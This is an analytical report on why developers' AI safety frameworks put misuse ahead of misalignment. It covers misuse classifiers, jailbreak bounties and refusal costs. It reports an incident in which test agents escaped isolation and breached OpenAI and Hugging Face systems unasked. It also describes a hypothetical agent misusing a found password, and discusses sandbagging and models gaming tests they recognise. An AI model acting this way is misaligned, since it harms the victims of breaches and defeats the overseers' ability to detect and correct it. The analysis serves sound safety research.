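# Why AI developers' safety frameworks put misuse before misalignment: the role of available safeguards

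## Misuse, misalignment and the categories in developers' safety frameworks

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if a model has one. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks published by December 2025, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

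Most of these policies start from harm that people could do with a model, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They have given less attention to harm that a model does without being asked. One explanation is that developers can screen out dangerous requests and keep selling the model, but they had little defence against a model with the wrong aims except not building it or not releasing it. Developers may instead have favoured the dangers they knew how to measure, or the ones governments already worried about.

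### One break-in, two causes

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned down to reveal their full ability. The agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. This is an example of misalignment, in which a model pursues actions or aims that its developer and users did not intend, whoever is using it.

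Now suppose a criminal with access to the same model tells it to break into Hugging Face, and it does so competently. The same model has broken into the same servers, but this is misuse, meaning severe harm that a person does using an AI model. The model did what its user wanted, and the fault lies with the user.

The difference between misuse and misalignment hardly matters to the victim, but it determines where the developer can intervene. Against misuse, the developer can train the model to refuse criminal requests, detect and close the criminal's account, or restrict the strongest capabilities to vetted users. These safeguards don't apply to the agents in OpenAI's test, because no malicious user was directing them. In such cases, the developer has to know what the model will do when nobody has asked for harm, or else build containment and monitoring that work whatever the model tries.

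OpenAI itself drew this distinction well before the incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, has separate lists of safeguards for "a malicious user" and for "a misaligned model". The two categories overlap somewhat. OpenAI notes that a model may carry out severe harm on its own because an adversary has subverted it, which is partly misuse by the adversary.

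The frameworks also use two related terms. Loss of control is when people can no longer steer or stop an AI system, usually because the system is misaligned. Deceptive alignment, as METR describes it, is when a model appears to share its developer's objectives while monitored but secretly pursues conflicting ones.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical weapons, for example, begins with a risk category and a threat model, which is an account of how the harm would happen. The main worry is that people without expert training could make a known pathogen or poison with a model's help.

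OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement.

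Developers then test the model against those thresholds. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could extract, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the scores and other evidence and can call for deeper studies, including laboratory work by outside evaluators. The group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

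When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have strong security controls against its theft, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. At the Critical threshold, the requirements start earlier, during development, and OpenAI committed to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

So the frameworks provide for a pause over misuse too. In its first framework, Meta committed to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk, and METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. The remedy explanation depends on how often developers expected to be able to mitigate the risk and continue.

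The cybersecurity category had its first Critical case in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI discussed the safeguards under two headings, robustness against cyber abuse and "alignment and monitoring", so this one category led to protections against both misuse and misalignment.

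### The categories from 2023 to 2026

The table below uses three labels for how developers treated misalignment. "Named" means that the developer listed misalignment, or loss of control or sabotage by a model, as a danger in its own right. "Indirect" means that the developer instead watched for abilities that a dangerous misaligned model would need, such as acting alone for long stretches, copying itself to other computers, or doing AI research. Automated research is included because a sudden acceleration in AI progress could be too fast for the oversight that keeps AI systems under human control, a risk that OpenAI described in 2025. "Absent" means that the developer did neither.

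OpenAI's entries come from its December 2023 beta (OpenAI, 2023) and version 2. METR lists the categories for Anthropic's version 2.2, Meta's first framework, xAI's framework and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. The entries for Google DeepMind's earlier and later revisions come from Google DeepMind (2025) and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and those for Meta's newer policy come from its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

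| Date | Framework | Risk categories | Misalignment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1 | Catastrophic misuse; autonomous capabilities | Indirect, through autonomy | History |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Indirect, through autonomy | History |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research | Indirect, through autonomy and AI research | History |
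| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Misuse; deceptive alignment | Named | History |
| 2025 | Meta, first framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Absent | History |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | Tracked: biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Five further areas under research | Indirect, through AI research; the rest under a research label | Current, with a rewrite announced |
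| 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | CBRN; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Indirect, through AI research | History |
| 2025 | xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Named | Latest as of December 2025 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Named | History |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3 | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research | Named, as sabotage | Latest full rewrite |
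| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment together | Named, at a lower level | Current |
| 2026 | Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Named | Current |

OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework has been pending since August 2026 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI conceded at the time that much of the document dated from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

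Most frameworks addressed misalignment at least indirectly, as METR's wider comparison of twelve policies also shows. Eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons in some form. Three (Google DeepMind, xAI and the Korean company Naver) explicitly name misalignment or loss of control, and another five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) address it through autonomy or automated AI research. The remaining four (Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA) listed neither misalignment nor these related threats, though Meta has since changed its list.

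### What a place in the framework was worth

A name on a list commits a developer to very little, and the details are where misalignment came off worse.

OpenAI's beta framework rated model autonomy on four levels. The top level, Critical, covered models that could survive and replicate "in the wild", steal themselves despite current security, or conduct AI research unaided. OpenAI wrote that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down, which is a worry about misalignment. But OpenAI introduced the category by warning that autonomy lets people carry out misuse at scale, and the levels measured a model's capabilities, not its tendencies. Only at the Critical level did OpenAI say it needed dependable evidence that a model was aligned well enough not to start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed.

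Version 2 split model autonomy into separate categories. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, OpenAI's name for a risk with binding thresholds. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without binding thresholds, because it judged their threat models too immature. Two other Research Categories, about as close to misalignment as a framework gets, cover a model that hides its abilities during tests and a model that undermines its safeguards.

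The attached duties also differ. A model at High for biology needs security controls and safeguards against misuse before release, while a model at High for self-improvement needs only the security controls. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment in one Tracked Category, cybersecurity. Before a large-scale internal deployment of a model at High in that category, the company must show that the model will not act harmfully on its own or that oversight would catch it if it did. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI listed a misalignment report as a potential response, but only for a model already at High or Critical in a Tracked Category. Safeguards against misalignment therefore depended mostly on thresholds that OpenAI had defined by other dangers, and evidence of deception alone would not have triggered them.

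There is a reasonable case for using capability as the trigger and treating misalignment as one way a capability causes harm. A badly aligned model that can neither hack nor design a pathogen is unlikely to kill thousands of people, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at that scale or at hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The case is weakest for slow harms, such as a model quietly biasing safety research over months.

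Google DeepMind went further in naming misalignment as a risk, then partly drew back. Version 2.0 of its framework covered deceptive alignment, and version 3.0, in September 2025, had a separate set of misalignment thresholds. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported that the company had widened its reviews to include scenarios in which a model resists shutdown. In version 3.1, the company merged misalignment into the machine-learning research category. The only level specific to a misaligned model, which covers stealth and situational awareness, is now a Tracked Capability Level. The company created this grade for "significant" risks, below the "severe" risks marked by its Critical Capability Levels.

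The lower grade is easier to satisfy. A model at a Critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, but a model at a tracked level does not. Google DeepMind may also accept a model at the stealth level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. It is debatable whether this was a demotion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts the tracked levels among the improvements, presumably because they catch risks earlier, though it faults the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment. The misalignment rules are also broader than the misuse rules in one respect, because they apply to high-risk use inside the company, while the misuse mitigations apply only to external release.

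By 2026 the gap in naming had largely closed. Meta added loss of control to its list, and Anthropic's version 3 has a threshold for sabotage. When Anthropic (2026) proposed legal duties for developers that June, it listed loss of control alongside biological weapons and offensive cyber operations. OpenAI (2026) included loss of control in a separate document on legal compliance, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. At the end of November, OpenAI suggested an industry-wide threshold that would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This would define a threshold by the state of a safeguard, which departs from the older design.

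### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that developers "chose" misuse over misalignment may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim about intention is that developers knowingly gave misalignment a lesser place to avoid the pauses it might force on them. Establishing this would take internal records, such as a draft threshold deleted because the next model would cross it, or testimony from people who took part. Published frameworks are weak evidence either way. The beta version of OpenAI's framework required evidence of alignment, which a company trying to avoid the subject could have left out. A cynic could reply that the requirement applied at a level no model was near in 2023, so it placed no burden on OpenAI then. The same document also described the framework as one part of a wider approach that included alignment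 research, so its brief treatment of misalignment doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI was putting little effort into the problem.

The remedy explanation proper is the more modest claim that the existence of a usable safeguard influenced which risks became categories, or how firmly a developer committed itself. This claim does not assume bad faith, since a team that has to carry out its own policy will tend to write rules it knows how to meet.

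The evidence here includes the reasons developers gave at the time and the order of events, such as whether a category gained a binding threshold only after a safeguard for it appeared. The most informative cases would be those where the explanations lead to different predictions, such as a danger that is easy to test for and alarms governments but has no remedy. OpenAI's beta framework contains one direct statement on remedies. Its reasons for grouping risks by domain included more options for tailored mitigations, "to help minimize the need for broader, more disruptive actions". This shows that OpenAI considered remedies in the design, but not that their availability kept misalignment out, since the framework's risk categories also included model autonomy and persuasion, for which tailored safeguards were much less obvious. The five criteria that OpenAI adopted in 2025 for Tracked Categories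 also do not include the existence of a safeguard.

The last claim, about outcome, is that misuse ended up with firmer thresholds and duties than misalignment, whatever anybody intended. The frameworks and the record of which releases and training runs developers held back can settle this. The frameworks support the claim well for 2023 to 2025 and less well for 2026. But the outcome fits the rival explanations equally well. A developer that thought misalignment was the greater danger could still have written a framework about pathogens and hacking if those were the only abilities it trusted itself to test.

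## How misuse safeguards let developers keep releasing models

Available safeguards can explain why developers put misuse before misalignment only if, by 2025, developers had safeguards against misuse that worked while a model stayed on sale. Without them, misuse would have been no easier to address than misalignment. The evidence that developers had them is fairly good, though most of it comes from the developers themselves and concerns biological and chemical weapons.

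At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Constitutional Classifiers* to build protections that "enable the wide deployment of LLMs with advanced scientific capabilities" (LLMs are large language models). The company's announcement of the work, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), linked it to the safety framework, under which Anthropic could release a model that had passed its threshold for CBRN weapons if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The obstacle was jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

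Two months later, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gave the idea a general form. For every plausible known way a malicious user could cause severe harm, OpenAI has to make at least one of three claims. "Robustness" means users cannot get the dangerous help from the model. "Usage monitoring" means OpenAI can stop users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. "Trust-based access" means the people who have the model will not use it to cause that harm. OpenAI also wrote in the change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability", which is close to the premise.

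### Refusal training

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, is the oldest safeguard developers use to support a claim of robustness. It adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but it burdens people whose harmless requests are refused because they resemble dangerous ones.

That burden varies a lot, even between models from one company. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological sequences for hazards, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxins, 82.8%, but also 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused neither kind. A biologist working with harmless sequences would hardly notice the refusals from Opus 4.8 but might give up on Sonnet 5. Such refusals can come from the model's training or from filters around it,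 and they look much the same to the customer.

Refusal training is also weak against anyone who tries to get round it. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of attack attempts, a model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them and a safety-trained model to about 14%. Both rates are low, probably because many attackers had altered the questions. Against a set of synthetic jailbreaks, the safety-trained model failed 86% of the time. OpenAI has since changed its method, and its *GPT-5* describes "safe-completions" as its latest approach to safety training. But a developer that had only refusal training in early 2025 could not have convincingly claimed that its safeguards were robust.

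### Classifiers

Classifiers made that claim plausible. Anthropic's are smaller language models that monitor the main model's inputs and outputs. To build them, the company writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed and what is not. A language model then generates many example requests and answers for each entry, along with translations and disguised versions, to train the classifiers. In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer as the model produced it and could cut it off partway.

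Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 testers, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most of the questions in a field. Graders compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, no tester had found a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. The best tester got fully detailed answers to six.

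The paper's abstract leads with this result, but the prototype was unsellable, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less compute, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 synthetic prompts. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, an increase that Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. Serving the model took 23.7% more compute. Unlike the prototype, this version was practical to sell, but it had not been through the prototype's lengthy testing by human attackers.

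A public demonstration in February 2025 partly filled this gap. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on a system that protected eight chemical-weapons questions. It held for five days, but by the end four people had got past all eight questions, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. Anthropic noted that attacks were easier than they would be in practice, because participants got instant grading and the company did not patch the system during the demonstration. Even so, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reported that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

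The next generation was designed mainly to reduce compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that assesses the answer in the context of the request. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a lightweight filter in front of it. In the final system, the filter is a "probe", a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. It adds almost no compute because the main model already produces that activity. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the more compute-intensive classifier. The table shows how four designs fared against testers with eight CBRN questions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them.

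| Design | Compute for screening (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier and probe together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

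The saving in compute is the firmest result. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the first generation, which makes the drop about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

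The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. At the first generation's rate of failure, 198,000 attack queries would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, a system no better than the first generation would still have shown one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably more robust than the first, but a single discovery can't establish by how much, or whether the final system is more robust than the design before it.

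### Monitoring and account bans

Some requests will get past both safeguards, and OpenAI's second claim covers these cases. OpenAI lists measures including models that scan requests, answers and patterns of use for signs of harm, human reviewers for difficult cases, bans for users or whole organisations, and channels to law enforcement. To check that the system works, OpenAI proposes to measure how fast its reviewers respond, how long a known jailbreak stays open, and how many accounts a tester can create without detection.

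Monitoring doesn't have to keep up with the conversation, so it can use slower and better models. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, describes how OpenAI's Safety Reasoner sometimes runs after the answer has been sent, on content selected by small, fast classifiers. Monitoring requires compute and paid reviewers, and it takes some privacy from every customer whose conversations it covers. Only users whom the developer bans, rightly or wrongly, lose access to the service.

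Banning a user days after their first dangerous question helps only if the harm takes longer than that to prepare. Anthropic built its biological defences on the assumption that it does. The company says the people it worries about most would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making a weapon is slow and a novice cannot tell good advice from bad. Consultations with biosecurity experts support that view, but it remains an assumption, and Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker where a little guidance would be enough.

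Developers can also use attacks found through monitoring to repair their safeguards. In one experiment, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks and trained a classifier on variations of the first half. Attacks from the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying such a change can take days. The change was worse for legitimate users, because the classifier's false alarms on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

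### Access for vetted users

Trusted access is for people with a good reason to ask dangerous questions. A vaccine laboratory needs to discuss pathogens, and a security team has to look for the same vulnerabilities an attacker would.

Anthropic vets these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, how well it protects its systems, and whether it has followed the usage policy before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) limits the arrangement to organisations that already have a relationship with the company. Customers who pass are exempt from certain classifiers, but Anthropic continues to monitor their use and can switch the classifiers back on. OpenAI's version 2 lists similar measures, such as identity checks, rate limits, and release to a small group before a wider one.

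Applying for an exemption involves paperwork and delay, which are probably hardest on people without an institution behind them. An independent researcher or a new company may have the same need as a large drug firm but much less to show a reviewer. For the developer, each application takes staff time, and each exemption adds a risk that a thief could steal the customer's credentials and use them to get past the safeguards. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, particularly those of exempt organisations.

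Trusted access matters more in cybersecurity than in biology, because much defensive work looks like an attack. A classifier that blocked every attempt to exploit a security hole would block many of the model's best customers. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

### The first releases that relied on these safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of protections. The company had not established that the model needed them, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to CBRN weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold of being able to significantly help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Anthropic released it with real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, exemptions for vetted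 users, and a bounty of up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks.

In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the new classifiers blocked every exchange from an internal trial on planning a biological attack and 99.7% of 10,000 disguised versions of harmful biology questions. They blocked smaller shares of two public question sets, 64.6% of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic didn't expect full coverage of these sets, because they leave out the most dangerous questions.

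Anthropic itself decided whether this met the framework's standard. The framework asked for safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It considered stricter readings and rejected them, partly because they could have required "extraordinarily restrictive measures that entail disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Anthropic therefore considered cost when judging what was enough. This is a normal way to manage risk, but it means Anthropic to some extent fitted the rule and the available safeguard to each other.

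OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software to complete tasks. Like Anthropic, it acted without proof that the model was dangerous, treating it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* states that there was no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and this one was a little better.

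Outside testers found some reason for caution. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent a few hours with an unrestricted version. They thought it would most benefit graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, for whom it might turn days of research into minutes. They also found errors that could set a semi-skilled user back by months.

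OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with what it called its most comprehensive set of safeguards, as quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*. These were refusal training for requests with both good and bad uses, always-on classifiers, monitors that reason about content, and an enforcement process. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quoted an OpenAI staff member who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections. After the release, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would defeat ten safety questions.

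In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. By July, when it released ChatGPT Agent, it could no longer make that argument about biology. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the launch, notes that this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards and not just on the model's lack of dangerous abilities.

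OpenAI then treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and released it too. In February 2026 it extended the practice to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as High as a precaution, according to the model's system card.

In each case, the developer decided that a model had reached a threshold, or might have, and released it. The companies deserve credit for these precautionary decisions, but the safeguards also made the decisions easier. If the only response to a possible High rating had been to withhold the model, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to wait for definitive evidence. Because they had classifiers ready, they could act before the evidence was definitive and still release the model.

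### What a filter costs compared with a delay

Suppose a developer handles 100 million requests a day and earns one cent from each, or $1 million a day. It spends half of that on compute. Its previous model would bring in $900,000 a day, so withholding the new one costs $100,000 a day. These amounts are invented, but the refusal rates and compute costs below are published figures.

The 2026 classifiers refuse 0.05% of requests, which is 50,000 a day. Even if all of those requests are harmless and customers pay nothing for them, the developer loses $500 a day. The extra 1% of compute costs $5,000, so the classifiers cost $5,500 a day, about a twentieth of the cost of holding the model back.

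The 2025 version refuses an additional 0.38% of requests, or 380,000, which loses the developer $3,800. It also uses 23.7% more compute, which costs $118,500. The total of $122,300 is more than the developer would lose by keeping the old model. The prototype would be far more expensive, since refusing 44% of requests loses $440,000 before any spending on compute.

Whether the classifiers cost less than a delay depends on how much better the new model is than the old one. If the old model would bring in only $500,000 a day, even the 2025 classifiers cost about a quarter as much as a delay. Anthropic presumably made a similar comparison when it accepted what it called a moderate overhead for Opus 4. The refusal rate gets most of the attention, but in this example it was the smaller part of the cost. The classifiers became cheap in 2026 mainly because screening took less compute.

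An average refusal rate doesn't show how refusals are distributed among users. Suppose that 500,000 of the 100 million requests come from biologists and chemists, and that all 50,000 refusals fall on them. One in ten of their requests would then be refused, while other users would be unaffected. The assumption is extreme, but Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

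This concentration suits a business, though it annoys the people affected. Most customers never encounter the safeguard and get a model with its abilities intact. Scientists who do encounter it can apply for an exemption, which may win their loyalty. The developer can also decide how much inconvenience to tolerate. When Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds of their 2025 classifiers, they first limited false refusals, for example to an increase of no more than 0.5% on a set of everyday conversations, and then looked for the settings that blocked the most jailbreaks within those limits.

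Developers can also reuse safeguards from one model to the next. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards beyond those it has already built and tested. A second pause, by contrast, sets a developer back as much as the first.

### Where the safeguards give out

Independent testers still find ways around these safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design in the table during the bounty, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that outside experts later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for the Opus 4 classifiers also found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it could fix.

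Anthropic did not aim for perfect protection against the use of Claude Opus 4 to make biological weapons. Before launch, it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10–20% of days. The company defends this level of protection on the grounds that a novice would need help over many weeks and that a jailbreak often makes the answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried.

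Safeguards may also be more effective against misuse that takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues assume that a skilled attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each stage of a long process. With ten stages, the chance of getting detailed help at all of them is about 0.6%. However, this treats the stages as independent and equally difficult, and an attacker who has found a good jailbreak will probably succeed at many stages together. They call their model illustrative, and it shouldn't be treated as much more than that.

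The larger weakness is limited coverage. At the Opus 4 launch, the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, though the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the new measures were not designed to stop jailbreaks that work on only some questions. The 2025 tests used a chatbot and a fixed list of questions, so they don't show how well classifiers work when a model uses software tools. A flaw elsewhere in the system can also undo a good classifier. During the first bounty, a programming error let a short stretch of text reach the user after the classifier had flagged it.

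Misuse safeguards also depend on whether developers have anticipated the right attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon. A classifier trained on the wrong scenario could have an excellent block rate and still do little to prevent misuse.

Most of these safeguards exist only on the developer's own servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without the classifier, and the developer has no account to monitor or close. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but further training can undo it, so OpenAI's framework suggests including such retraining in tests of any model whose parameters the company intends to publish. A stolen model would also lack the protections that had justified its release, so Anthropic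 paired its classifiers for Opus 4 with more than 100 security controls.

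## Why misalignment had no comparable remedy

If available safeguards explain why developers put misuse first, developers must also have lacked comparable safeguards against a misaligned model. The safeguards that let Anthropic and OpenAI keep releasing models work by detecting dangerous requests or dangerous people, but a misaligned model can cause harm when neither is present.

### Safeguards without a malicious user

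Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a fault in its billing software. The agent comes across an administrator's password and uses it to change systems outside its task, because that finishes the job faster. The request was harmless, so refusal training would not lead the model to decline it, and a classifier that screens requests would not flag it. Banning the customer would punish the victim and leave other customers using the same model. Vetting customers doesn't help much either, since vetted customers get access to the model's fullest abilities and may have the most valuable systems for a misaligned model to damage.

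Trust-based access, one of the three claims OpenAI can make about its safeguards against malicious users, therefore loses most of its value. The other two, robustness and usage monitoring, keep some of theirs. OpenAI notes that these safeguards can also limit what a misaligned model does with its own abilities or another model's. For example, a classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent does so whether a terrorist asked for them or the model produced them unprompted.

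But a classifier of that kind covers a particular subject, and harm from misalignment isn't confined to one. Anthropic could write a constitution for chemical weapons because experts can list the chemistry that matters. Nobody can write such a list for misalignment, because copying a file or changing a line of code may be correct in one task and sabotage in the next. A monitor needs information about what the user asked for and what the model had permission to do, and it may have to follow a long series of actions before the problem becomes visible. When OpenAI announced such monitoring for Astra, it warned customers that the system might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, including long-running agent tasks.

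A misaligned model can also do damage earlier, while the developer is still training or testing it and may have no product filter in place. Misuse by customers begins when they get access, so a developer can add most of its safeguards shortly before release. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had turned some safeguards down for the test that led to the break-in.

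This conflict is hard to avoid because the version of a model that best shows how dangerous its abilities are also has the fewest restraints. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs. It had not covered every training run, or every use of a trained model, that involved software tools.

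### Tests that a model can recognise

The remaining obstacle is evidence. Developers test a misuse classifier by having people pose as criminals and try to extract a forbidden answer, and any success is easy to see. In a test for misalignment, the potential adversary is the model itself, and if it recognises the test, it can behave well until the test is over.

Rare misbehaviour is hard to find even when a model isn't deceptive. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, and its developer tries it on 10,000 test tasks. The developer has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten incidents daily. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tests that resemble real use and find no serious harm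 in any of them. This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it doesn't, running more tests won't solve the problem.

Misuse testing has a similar difficulty, because criminals may find attacks that the testers missed. But a developer can strengthen misuse testing by paying the testers more or giving them more time. It is much less clear how to make a test of a model's aims more convincing to someone who suspects the model knows it is being tested.

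Anthropic encountered this problem in 2026. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. These tests should catch a repeat, but Anthropic said that finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remained difficult.

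### The five claims OpenAI could make about a misaligned model

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI listed five claims it could use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. As with misuse, it needs at least one claim for each plausible route to the harm.

"Lack of autonomous capability" means that the model can't carry out the harm by itself. This claim depends on an evaluation rather than a safeguard. OpenAI would need tests showing that the model can't complete the long series of actions in the threat model without human direction. Developers made a similar argument about biology before 2025, and this one will also hold only for a limited time, because developers are trying to sell agents that work alone for longer. A model might also underperform deliberately, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI proposes to find a testing method that overcomes this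 or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

"Value alignment" means that the model applies human values in unfamiliar situations, without instructions, and shows very little sign of deception or scheming (secretly pursuing aims that it conceals). OpenAI would train the model on values and rely on them carrying over to new cases, and it might use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to detect or correct deception. As evidence, it suggests having testers build environments that probe the model's limits, and checking reports and records from past deployments for unexpected failures. Those records provide some evidence about a model already in use, but for a new model they mainly describe how its predecessors behaved.

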